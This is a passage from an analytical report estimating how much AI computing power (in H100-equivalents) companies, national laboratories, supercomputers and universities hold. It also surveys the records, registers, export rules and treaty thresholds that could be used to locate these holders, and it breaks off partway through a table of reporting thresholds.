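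A better limit comes from the Nvidia chips that had no named owner at the end of 2025, which totaled 3.4 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of them. If they own half, 1.7 million are left, and smuggled chips probably account for 660,000 of those. Companies, national laboratories and universities would then share about 1 million. At the low end, Tesla alone had 120,000, and all other companies combined probably had at least as many. This suggests that company fleets total 250,000 to 1 million H100e, with half a million as a reasonable middle estimate.

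If other companies expanded as fast as Tesla, the middle figure roughly doubled to a million by October 2026. This is quite possible, since the extra half million would be only 8 percent of what ACIE customers bought in those nine months. These companies' share of the world's compute may not have risen, because the hyperscalers and GPU clouds also grew very quickly.

### Server makers' sales

Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Supermicro buy Nvidia chips and sell servers built with them. Their sales offer another way to estimate how many AI chips companies run. At $50,000 per Blackwell GPU, $1 billion of rack sales is 20,000 GPUs, equivalent to 50,000 H100s.

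Adding server sales to the ACIE figure would count the same chips twice, because Nvidia already counted them when it sold them to the server maker. The price per H100e is also higher in a server sale because it covers the server maker's other parts and profit, so a billion dollars of server sales represents fewer chips than a billion dollars of Nvidia's revenue.

The larger difficulty is that server makers sell to GPU clouds and AI labs as well as to ordinary companies. If a server maker sold $10 billion of AI servers, about 500,000 H100e, and four-fifths went to GPU clouds, only 100,000 H100e would belong in a count of company fleets. Counting all 500,000 would make the estimate five times too high. Even the sales that a server maker labels "enterprise" can include sales to small regional clouds.

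The buyer on the invoice may not be the final owner. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth up to $2.5 billion to China. At $20,000 per H100e, that is up to about 125,000 H100e, slightly more than Tesla's fleet in September 2025. A sales report could show those servers as an ordinary purchase by a company in another country.

### Surveys of on-premises AI

Surveys that ask companies whether they run AI on their own machines don't measure how many chips those companies have. Tesla and a law firm with a single server would each count as one "yes", so a survey in which half the companies answered "yes" could be consistent with almost any number of chips.

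Surveys are more useful as a plausibility check. If 10,000 companies each had the four-server room described above, they would own 320,000 H100e, well within the range for company fleets. If a survey implied that 100,000 companies had such rooms, the total would be 3.2 million H100e. That is nearly all of the Nvidia compute without a named owner, and it would leave almost nothing for the smaller clouds. In that case, the typical room would have to be much smaller, or many of the companies would have to be running AI on ordinary processors or desktop machines.

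A survey would have to ask each company how many accelerators it owns and which models. It would also need to reach the largest owners, because missing one company like Tesla would matter more than missing thousands of small firms.

### Workstations, gaming cards and cars

An accelerator in a data center and a graphics card in a desktop computer can run much of the same AI software, but Nvidia separates them by product in its accounts. Its "Edge Computing" segment covers PCs, game consoles, workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers), robots, cars and mobile-phone base stations. Our World in Data (2026) checked eight quarters that Nvidia had reported under both its old and new segments and found that Edge Computing equals everything Nvidia previously reported outside its data center business.

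Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, compared with $107.6 billion for data centers. Gaming cards do far more arithmetic per dollar than data-center chips, so dividing the $8.2 billion by $20,000 would not give a meaningful number of H100e. Gaming cards also have less memory and slower connections to each other, which makes them much harder to combine for training a large model.

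Some of this hardware goes to companies for AI work. Nvidia reported in May that strong demand for Blackwell workstations had contributed to the segment's growth, while consumer demand fell slightly. An engineering firm with 500 of these workstations has a fair amount of computing power, but it counts as a mid-tier holder only if it also owns data-center chips.

The boundary is less clear when a company puts desktop cards into racks, as CoreWeave did early on. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave's 2022 fleet included RTX cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming and workstations, alongside data-center chips such as the A100. Revenue figures would count such cards as consumer hardware even though they were running in a data center. A small server on a factory floor is just as hard to classify, because Nvidia's chief financial officer has listed "enterprise edge" among the ACIE customers.

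Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes ACIE as its "neocloud, industrial, and enterprise customers", so a carmaker's training cluster belongs there, while the computers in its cars count as edge products. Tesla has both, but it designs the chips in its cars itself. It has delivered more than 10 million cars and runs most of its inference in them. Neither Nvidia's revenue nor the 120,000 H100e includes the computing power in those cars.

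## National laboratories, public supercomputers and universities

Laboratories and universities usually announce how many chips they have bought and where the machine is, so their chips are easier to count than those of companies. Governments, public laboratories and universities together owned roughly 1 to 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their machines include several of the best-known computers in the world, but a machine near the top of the scientific rankings can be small compared with those used by AI labs.

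### From 60 percent of the largest machines to 15

The public sector used to own most of the large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traced the change with a dataset of about 500 machines that started running between 2019 and early 2025. Each machine had chips suited to AI training, all on one campus, and when it started running, it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

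The researchers found most of their candidates through automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", repeated for every 12-day period. A language model picked out names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages this produced, leaving about 2,500 possible machines, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year. It often gives a machine's number of accelerator cores, the small processing units inside a GPU. Dividing that by the number of cores in one GPU gives the number of GPUs.

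Governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019, but only about 15 percent in March 2025. By then companies owned about 80 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The main reason for the shift is that companies spend more on their machines. xAI's Colossus, the largest machine in the dataset, cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each. The computing power of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company machines. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles every two years.

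The 15 percent is a share of the machines that Pilz and colleagues found, not of the world's compute. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that meets their definition, and most of what is missing belongs to companies. They found 43 percent of Meta's computing power, for example, 10 percent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Governments are much more open. A correction has to allow for both:

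public share of the world = public share of the dataset × (coverage of all machines ÷ coverage of public machines)

If the dataset includes nearly every large public machine, the result is between 1.5 percent (15% × 10%) and 3 percent (15% × 20%). If it includes only half of them, the range is 3 to 6 percent. The biggest gap is probably in China, where owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022.

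A rough comparison with the world total supports the lower range. The machines in the dataset add up to a little over 1 million H100e, so public owners had about 160,000. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had nearly 7 million at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, which suggests perhaps 8 million in March 2025. On these figures, the public share was about 2 percent.

The 1 percent threshold leaves out most universities. Once Colossus had 200,000 chips, a new machine needed the computing power of about 2,000 H100s to qualify, and few universities have that much.

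### Why a Top500 rank misstates AI capacity

The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons often need that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models work well with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and chipmakers have sped up those calculations much more than 64-bit ones.

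Two machines with similar scores can therefore be very different for AI. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. Eagle's Linpack score is only about 30 percent higher, but it can do nearly seven times as many 8-bit operations per second. Dividing each machine's score by its H100e shows how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Machine | Linpack score (petaflops) | H100e | Teraflops of score per H100e |
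|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 440 | 2,200 | 200 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 7,300 | 185 |
| JUPITER | 1,000 | 24,000 | 42 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 44,000 | 41 |
| Eagle | 560 | 14,700 | 38 |
| Horizon | 132 | 10,000 | 13 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and a teraflop is a trillion. Estimating Horizon's AI capacity from its score using Fugaku's ratio would give about 660 H100e, a fifteenth of the real number.

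Newer machines rank lowest relative to their AI capacity, because Nvidia gave its Blackwell chips less 64-bit speed than the earlier Hoppers. Two machines that joined the list in November 2026 show the effect. South Korea's Hangang is No. 12 with 342.6 petaflops, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese report on the ranking (翁, 2026). It uses Nvidia's GH200, which pairs a Hopper GPU with an ordinary processor and is worth one H100e. If Hangang has as many of these chips per petaflop as JUPITER, it has about 8,200. Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, is No. 24, but its 4,000 Blackwells are worth 10,000 H100e, so it has more AI capacity than Hangang.

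China's LineShine, the No. 1 supercomputer, scored 2,198 petaflops on Linpack without any GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. It has 13.8 million cores in about 45,000 CPUs. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that it came fourth on a test closer to AI work. If the ratio of its 8-bit speed to its Linpack score is the same as Fugaku's, LineShine has about 11,000 H100e of computing power, a quarter of El Capitan's. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips doesn't include such CPUs.

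Many machines are missing from the list because taking part is voluntary. A cloud company has little reason to interrupt paying customers for a benchmark or to show competitors what it owns. The entry requirement is now 2.857 petaflops, which about 70 GH200s could reach. Thousands of company clusters could probably qualify.

The list has also barely changed since June 2026. The November edition added only 27 machines, the fewest ever, and TOP500 (2026), the organization behind the ranking, reports no change in the top ten. The combined score of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 percent. AI compute grew far faster over the same period, but mostly in clusters that don't appear on the list.

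### The largest public machines in H100e

The United States has 163 of the 500 machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), and the three largest American ones are at Department of Energy laboratories. The table converts those three and eight other important public machines to H100e:

| Machine | Location | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
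| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | about 44,000 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 63,744 Intel Max | 32,000–54,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | 2,500–6,500 AMD MI355X (inferred) | 6,000–16,000 |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | about 10,700 Nvidia GH200 | 10,700 |
| Horizon | Texas, US | 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 |
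| Hangang | South Korea | 8,200 Nvidia GH200 (inferred) | 8,200 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Kashiwa, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |
| Fugaku | Kobe, Japan | none | 2,200 |
| **Total** | | | **156,000–188,000** |

Tesla's two clusters in Texas, with 190,000 to 250,000 H100e, probably have more computing power than all eleven machines together. CoreWeave has at least eight times as much.

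El Capitan's figure is based on Pilz and colleagues' estimate that it has 22 percent of the peak performance of Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s. On a benchmark of AI-like work, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which is just under 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

Frontier's size in H100-equivalents depends on which number format is used for the comparison. Pilz and colleagues put it at 14,566 in one table, comparing its 16-bit speed with the H100's. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit form, while Frontier's chips are no faster. This report's H100e divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which puts Frontier at about 7,300.

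Aurora is the hardest to convert to H100e. At Intel's rated 8-bit speed, it would have about 54,000 H100e, more than El Capitan, which Pilz and colleagues call the largest known public machine. But the 64-bit peak that Argonne lists for Aurora is only about 60 percent of the total of Intel's chip ratings, probably because the chips run at a lower clock speed. If the 8-bit speed is lower by the same proportion, Aurora has about 32,000 H100e.

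Lux's Top500 rank limits the range of its possible chip count. It entered the November list at No. 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), so its score must be between Hangang's 343 petaflops and Horizon's 132. AMD rates Lux's MI355X chips at about 79 teraflops each in 64-bit work. If each chip achieves two-thirds of that in the test, Lux has between 2,500 and 6,500 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e.

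JUPITER is Europe's largest public machine and the first outside the United States to reach 1,000 petaflops on the TOP500 list, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Britain's largest, Isambard-AI, has less than a quarter of JUPITER's AI capacity. Japan had 44 machines on the June list, more than any country except the United States, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Fugaku, the most famous of them, has only about a third of the AI capacity of ABCI 3.0, which ranks far below it on the list.

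Public budgets are a poor way to estimate these numbers because laboratories often get large discounts. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or roughly $13,600 per H100e, while Nvidia's customers paid about $43,000 per H100e in 2024. Dividing El Capitan's budget by the market price would have given 14,000 H100e instead of 44,000. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for the GPUs in Summit, its leading machine of 2019.

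### When a company builds the machine

A laboratory normally buys its supercomputer from a manufacturer and owns it. But Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Oak Ridge hosts Lux while AMD, Oracle and the server maker HPE pay for the hardware and software, and that the laboratory and the companies share the computing power.

Press reports disagree about how the deal is funded. SiliconANGLE describes mixed public and private funding, possibly because the $1 billion deal also covers a later machine, Discovery. MeriTalk quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that Discovery went through a competitive procurement, while Lux was the first of the new kind of partnership. So the government is probably buying Discovery in the usual way, and the companies are mainly contributing to Lux.

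Nobody has published who legally owns Lux. Pilz and colleagues would probably classify it as mixed, the category they use when owners come from both the public and private sectors or when a private project gets more than a quarter of its money from a government. Epoch AI assigns chips to whoever effectively controls them. Oak Ridge controls the building and the electricity, but a company that paid for the chips and uses some of them also has a claim to control them. If Oracle owned the chips, they would belong in the hyperscalers' total.

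This hardly matters for Lux, which has at most 16,000 H100e, but it would matter for the much larger machines the department has planned. In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory announced Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwells, and Equinox, with 10,000, in a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Together, those chips would equal about 275,000 H100e. The department's four machines in the table total 89,000 to 121,000 H100e, so putting Solstice in the wrong category would badly distort the public total.

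Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to AI computing on its own chips, which stay in the hyperscalers' total.

The partnerships are meant to be faster than ordinary procurement, and MeriTalk reports that the Department of Energy expects them to cut the time it takes to build a supercomputer from years to months. The department expected to deploy Lux in early 2026, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on November 20 that it was live. That was months late but only about a year after the announcement.

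### Planned machines

The public total could grow quickly if governments build what they have announced. An overview by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) covered nine planned Department of Energy supercomputers, including Solstice and Equinox. Argonne expected to receive Equinox in 2026. The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), plans two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission will help assess nuclear weapons without test explosions.

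Europe's plans are larger. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Five sites filled with Blackwells would have

5 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100e

That is more than 50 times JUPITER's computing power, and newer chips would raise the figure. The Commission wants companies and governments to pay for the sites together, so GPU clouds or other companies may end up owning much of this compute. Adding all of it to the public total would be a mistake, for the same reason that most "sovereign AI" chips don't belong there.

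Britain plans to expand its public AI computing resource, which includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030. Even that might not raise the public share of world compute, because the world's total tripled in 2025 and at that rate would grow 27-fold in three years.

### What universities own

The Texas Advanced Computing Center, part of the University of Texas at Austin, has nearly 5,500 GPUs, the most at any US university, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026). Its Horizon supercomputer has 4,000 of them, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. If the other 1,500 are worth at most one H100 each, the center has no more than about 11,500 H100 equivalents, under 1 percent of what CoreWeave runs.

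The university advertises 20 exaflops of 16-bit AI performance for Horizon, but this figure can't be compared directly with H100e. It equals 5,000 teraflops per GPU, twice what a Blackwell can do in ordinary 16-bit calculations. The figure probably assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if enough of the model's numbers are zero. Epoch AI's unit excludes this shortcut. Dividing 20 exaflops by the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed would therefore give 20,000 H100e, twice the right number.

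Horizon is a university machine, but it is also a national one because the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for it and researchers across the country can use it. Similarly, the University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI with government money. Adding separate counts of national and university machines could easily count both systems twice.

Other campus machines are much smaller. Georgia Tech (2026) built Nexus with the University of Illinois and NSF support, and opened it to researchers nationwide in October 2026. At $20,000 per H100e, the NSF's $20 million award would buy 1,000 H100e if all of it went on chips, and perhaps somewhat more with an academic discount. Universities can buy more by pooling money. Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York State, started with plans for over $400 million of public and private funding. At the same price, $400 million would buy 20,000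 H100e, but the consortium also has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

Individual researchers often have access to very little computing power. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Only 10 percent could use H100s, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and the survey is two years old.

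A survey like this can't produce a total because it measures access. If 200 researchers share a cluster of 100 GPUs, each can correctly report access to all 100, and their answers would add up to 20,000. As with companies, a useful census would list the chips each institution owns, then remove national machines that several institutions share.

An invented but plausible distribution gives a sense of scale. Suppose that ten American universities other than Texas have 2,000 H100e each and another 150 have 300 each:

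10 × 2,000 + 150 × 300 = 65,000 H100e

If the rest of the world's universities together have the same amount, the total is 130,000 H100e. The averages could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but a factor of ten is unlikely, because a typical large research university would then own 3,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what the Texas center has.

### Cloud credits and national access programs

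A cloud credit is a prepaid right to use a cloud company's machines. A university can use credits to get computing time without owning any chips. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 million of credits buys 500,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 57 H100s continuously for a year.

The main American access program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a National Science Foundation pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on machines that government agencies and universities already own, or for credits and other services that companies have donated. NAIRR therefore adds few chips to the public total, though it lets more people use existing ones.

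The donations are small by industry standards. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits when the pilot began. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 10 million GPU-hours, or about 1,140 H100s running for a year. CoreWeave runs more than a thousand times that much computing power.

Academics can't easily make up the difference by renting chips, either. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for them. Renting 2,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs about $2.9 million a month, more than many departments spend on research in a year.

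### The public and academic total

The eleven machines in the table, together with LineShine and Microsoft's Eagle, account for about half of the combined Top500 score of 19,570 petaflops. If every other machine on the list had JUPITER's ratio of AI capacity to score, those machines would total about 235,000 H100e. Companies own many of them, and older ones have less AI capacity for their score, so the publicly owned ones probably total between 50,000 and 200,000 H100e.

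Machines outside the list are the least certain part. They include most campus clusters and an unknown number of Chinese public machines.

| H100e | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the table | 130,000–155,000 | 155,000–190,000 |
| Other public machines on the Top500 | 50,000–150,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
| Campus clusters and other unlisted machines | 50,000–200,000 | 100,000–300,000 |
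| **Public and academic total** | **230,000–505,000** | **305,000–690,000** |
| World total | 20 million | about 40 million |
| **Share of the world** | **1.2–2.5%** | **0.8–1.7%** |

The world total for November 2026 is an estimate based on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's ACIE customers bought about 6 million H100e in the nine months to October and accounted for about 45 percent of its data center sales, so Nvidia sold roughly 13 million in all. Nvidia had supplied about two-thirds of the world's stock by the end of 2025. If it supplied the same share of new chips, the world added about 20 million H100e in those nine months, although many of the chips were not yet running.

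The range for the end of 2025 fits the corrected figure of 1.5 to 3 percent for March of that year, since the public share was falling. It also fits Nvidia's sales, which left about 1 million H100e of chips for laboratories, universities and companies with their own clusters at the end of 2025. If companies had half of that, about 500,000 remained for laboratories and universities. Adding El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, which use AMD and Intel chips, raises the limit to only about 600,000.

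Public and academic owners therefore had between 6 and 14 percent of the mid-tier's 3.6 million H100e. Even if the true figure for unlisted machines is 400,000, double the estimated 200,000, these owners had only about 3.5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

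## How these holders can be found

Owners of AI chips leave records when they buy the chips, borrow against them, connect them to the grid or describe them to investors. No single kind of record gives the owner, location and number of chips for every holder, so finding the mid-tier requires combining several kinds. In the table, the minimum sizes for grid records and satellite images are rough judgments.

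| Record | Owner | Location | Number of chips | Smallest holding it usually covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | First buyer only | Delivery address | Yes | One chip |
| Securities filings | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, or power instead | Whatever matters to investors |
| Loans secured on chips | Borrower | Mostly in private papers | Mostly in private papers | No fixed minimum |
| Grid connections and permits | Often only the developer | Yes | Power only | Several megawatts |
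| Satellite images | No | Yes | Rough power only | Tens of megawatts |
| Procurement notices | Yes | Usually | Often | One or two servers |
| Top500 | Usually | Usually | Often, from core counts | About 70 GH200s |

### Sales records

A handful of companies make nearly all the world's AI chips, and each has a record of who first bought its chips. Nvidia doesn't publish its customer list, but a government could demand it. Sales records cover purchases of any size, from a single server to a campus with 100,000 GPUs.

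The first buyer often isn't the owner, though. Suppose a regional bank wants ten AI servers. Nvidia sells the GPUs to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a local installer, who sets them up in the bank's cage in a shared data center. Nvidia's books show only the server maker. To reach the bank, an official needs three more sets of books, perhaps from three countries. If the server maker, the distributor and the installer can each match 90 percent of their chips to a buyer, the official can trace

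0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

of the chips to their owners. Large buyers tend to deal with Nvidia or a server maker directly, so the small holders are the ones most likely to drop out along the way.

Even a complete set of invoices gives only the servers' delivery addresses, and owners can later resell, move or hide their chips without the sellers finding out. Public estimates based on sales also provide little information about location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, assigns chips to companies but doesn't estimate which countries the chips are in.

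### Securities filings and loans

Publicly traded companies have to tell investors about anything important to their business. For a GPU cloud, that includes how much computing capacity it has, so CoreWeave reports its electrical power capacity and Nscale gave its number of GPUs in its prospectus.

A company has to report its chips if investors would care about them, which depends on the company's size. No rule sets a minimum number of chips. 5,000 H100s, which cost $175 million at $35,000 each, could be the main asset of a small cloud company, but a large bank could leave them out of its annual report.

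Private companies have to disclose less, but many borrow to buy their chips. A lender that accepts chips as security needs to know which machines it could seize. In the United States, the lender normally files a public notice with a state office to protect its claim against other creditors. The notice names the borrower and describes the collateral, but the description can be as short as "all assets". Any list of servers and addresses is usually in the private loan agreement, which an official would have to request.

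Announcements of large loans can be more useful, because a single one can show who owns a site, which state it is in and roughly how large it could be. When Nscale announced the loan for its North Carolina site, it gave a maximum of 40 MW, enough for about 35,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of 864 per MW.

Loan records don't identify owners who pay cash, as a profitable trading firm or drug maker can. The borrower may also be a company with an unfamiliar name that the real owner set up for one project. If a private cloud rents its space, the landlord is another source, because it knows who the tenant is and how much power the tenant has reserved, even if it has never counted the chips.

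### Electricity, permits and satellite images

A site that needs tens of megawatts usually requires a new grid connection, which the utility has to study and approve. It also needs building permits and, in many places, permits for its backup generators. These documents give an address and a maximum power, often a year or more before the first chip arrives. They may name the developer rather than the company that will hold the chips, and they don't show what kind of computers the site will hold. A building with 10 MW for equipment could hold about 12,000 H100e of Blackwells or no AI chips.

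Satellite images are useful for the same large sites. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in the images. If a campus has 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 MW of heat, its computers can't draw much more than 60 MW for long, which at Abilene's ratio is about 52,000 H100e. The real number would be lower if some chillers were spares or some halls were empty. The images don't show who owns the machines.

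Both methods work poorly for small holders, because a few racks can use the existing power supply of an ordinary building. Most data centers are also small. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study that the consultancy EY and the Borderstep Institute prepared for the European Commission, analyzed reports from 770 data centers in the European Union. Half of the centers had less than about 1.3 MW of computing equipment, enough for some 870 H100s, and only 55 had more than 10 MW. Public information about large sites is also incomplete. A separate Epoch AI database locates many of the largest AI data centers but covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

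### Procurement notices and the Top500

Public laboratories and universities usually have to advertise large purchases. In the EU, the threshold for equipment is roughly €140,000 to €220,000, depending on the buyer. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the eight GPUs in an AI server cost $240,000 to $320,000, so buying a single server can require a notice. The notice names the buyer and often gives the number of chips or the speed required.

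A university can buy without publishing a new tender notice by ordering under an agreement that it or a purchasing group advertised years earlier. Military buyers can keep their purchases secret. When companies pay for a machine on public land, as they apparently did for Lux at Oak Ridge, there may be no ordinary tender.

A Top500 entry is good evidence that a machine exists, but entry is voluntary, so a machine can exist without being listed. Both the list and press releases are biased toward machines that owners want to advertise. Pilz and colleagues built a dataset largely from these two sources. It includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs but misses most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Research firms such as SemiAnalysis have their own databases, but the public can't analyze them.

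### Grading the holders

The grades below describe what an outsider can learn without legal powers.

| Holder | Most useful records | What is usually missing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories and public supercomputers | Announcements, procurement notices, Top500 | Little, except for secret machines | Very good |
| Listed GPU clouds | Securities filings | Chips at each site | Good |
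| Companies with a dedicated AI building | Filings, permits, satellite images | Chip count, unless the company publishes it | Good to fair |
| University clusters | Procurement notices, university websites | A combined list | Fair |
| Large private GPU clouds | Lenders, landlords, press reports | Chip count and power | Fair |
| Small regional clouds | Sales records, their own advertising | Chip count and sometimes the real owner | Poor |
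| Company clusters in shared data centers or server rooms | Sales records | Everything, if the record ends at a reseller | Very poor |

At the end of 2025, the most visible holders (CoreWeave, Tesla and the named public machines) had about 1.1 million of the mid-tier's 3.6 million H100e, less than a third. The next 15 American and European GPU clouds had at most another 850,000. These clouds are easy to identify, but most of their chip counts are hard to find. At least 1.6 million H100e, over 40 percent of the tier, belonged to owners not named in any public estimate.

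A government would do better than this because it could demand records from Nvidia, server makers, lenders and landlords. It would still have trouble finding the holders in the last row. A company that bought its servers from a reseller, paid cash and put them in a shared data center appears in no public record. The reseller has the invoice and the landlord has the lease, but an official has to know which reseller or landlord to ask.

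### The European register

A register solves this by requiring the holder or its landlord to report. The EU already has one, although its purpose is to save energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of every data center with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment to report once a year. The report includes the names and contact details of the owner and operator, and the data center's municipality, floor area, installed power and electricity use.

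Epoch AI's estimate of 1,472 watts for an H100 and its supporting equipment converts the threshold into chips:

500,000 watts ÷ 1,472 watts = about 340 H100s

A data center running only Blackwells, at 2,080 watts each, would reach the 500 kW threshold with 240 chips, which provide about 600 H100e. With the hardware that Epoch AI projects for Sines in late 2027, 500 kW would run about 1,000 H100e. A threshold in kilowatts therefore lets increasingly powerful AI clusters go unregistered as chips improve, unless lawmakers keep lowering it. Germany has already set its threshold at 300 kW, or about 200 H100s.

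The register was far from complete in its first round, which covered data up to 2023. The EY and Borderstep study estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centers, so the 770 that reported were 35 percent. Participation was 73 percent in Germany and 15 percent in Ireland, and five countries supplied no data. The 35 percent is rough because the estimated total came partly from a voluntary directory, which misses some sites and probably includes others too small to have to report. No government could give the researchers a full count of its country's data centers.

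Operators risked little by ignoring the law. In *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, the Green Web Foundation said it knew of no consequences for failing to report. A pause would need penalties and probably inspections.

The register would also need different questions, because it doesn't record how many AI chips a site has. Just over half of the data centers that reported were colocation sites, whose operators name the owner of the data center but not the owners of the chips inside. EY and Borderstep found that these operators may not have full data on their tenants' servers. The regulation lets them collect this data from tenants anonymously, which is sensible for measuring energy use but leaves out the names needed for a pause.

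New rules will make some of this information public. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission put forward a rating scheme for data centers, described in its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the scheme covers individual data centers above 500 kW and had to pass a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027.

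The labels rate energy and water use, so they will help more with listing sites than with counting chips. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), exempts from reporting data centers that work only for defense and civil protection. A pause with the same exemption would leave out the military machines that Buterin most wanted to include. The draft defers the question of auditing reported data to a later review.

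### American export rules and chip-location bills

The United States collects information about AI chips mainly through export controls. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 concerns overseas data centers that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Anyone who supplies such a data center with advanced chips based on US technology needs a license if they know it provides these customers more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP.

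A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

That many H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 1.1 MW. The threshold applies to the compute these customers can use, so a cloud with 50,000 GPUs and no such customers is below it. Sites count together only if the operator has linked them to work as one system, so an operator with ten separate sites could apparently rent 700 H100e to Chinese companies at each one without needing a license.

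The rule still creates useful records. It is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and requires data centers to check who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to keep serving these customers. The license requirement doesn't cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

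The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters don't need one, but the exporter then has to report the shipment. Either way, the US government should get a record of each new legal shipment. This could make small Asian clouds much easier to find, although it would help little in finding chips that arrived before the rule.

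In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a related condition for certain chip exports. Applicants must list any remote users of the chips who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or several other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, to close the loophole for renting GPUs through the cloud.

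Other bills would use the chips themselves to verify their location. The best known is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before a company could export them. One method is to send the chip a coded message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. That is accurate enough to show that a chip is in the wrong part of the world, but not to identify the building it is in. Because the bill covers exports, it would do little to locate chips that American companies and universities keep in the United States.

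### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, proposes a much lower threshold. Its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would cover clusters of 16 H100e or more.

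| Law or proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | 340 | In force |
| German reporting law | 300 kW | 200 | In force |
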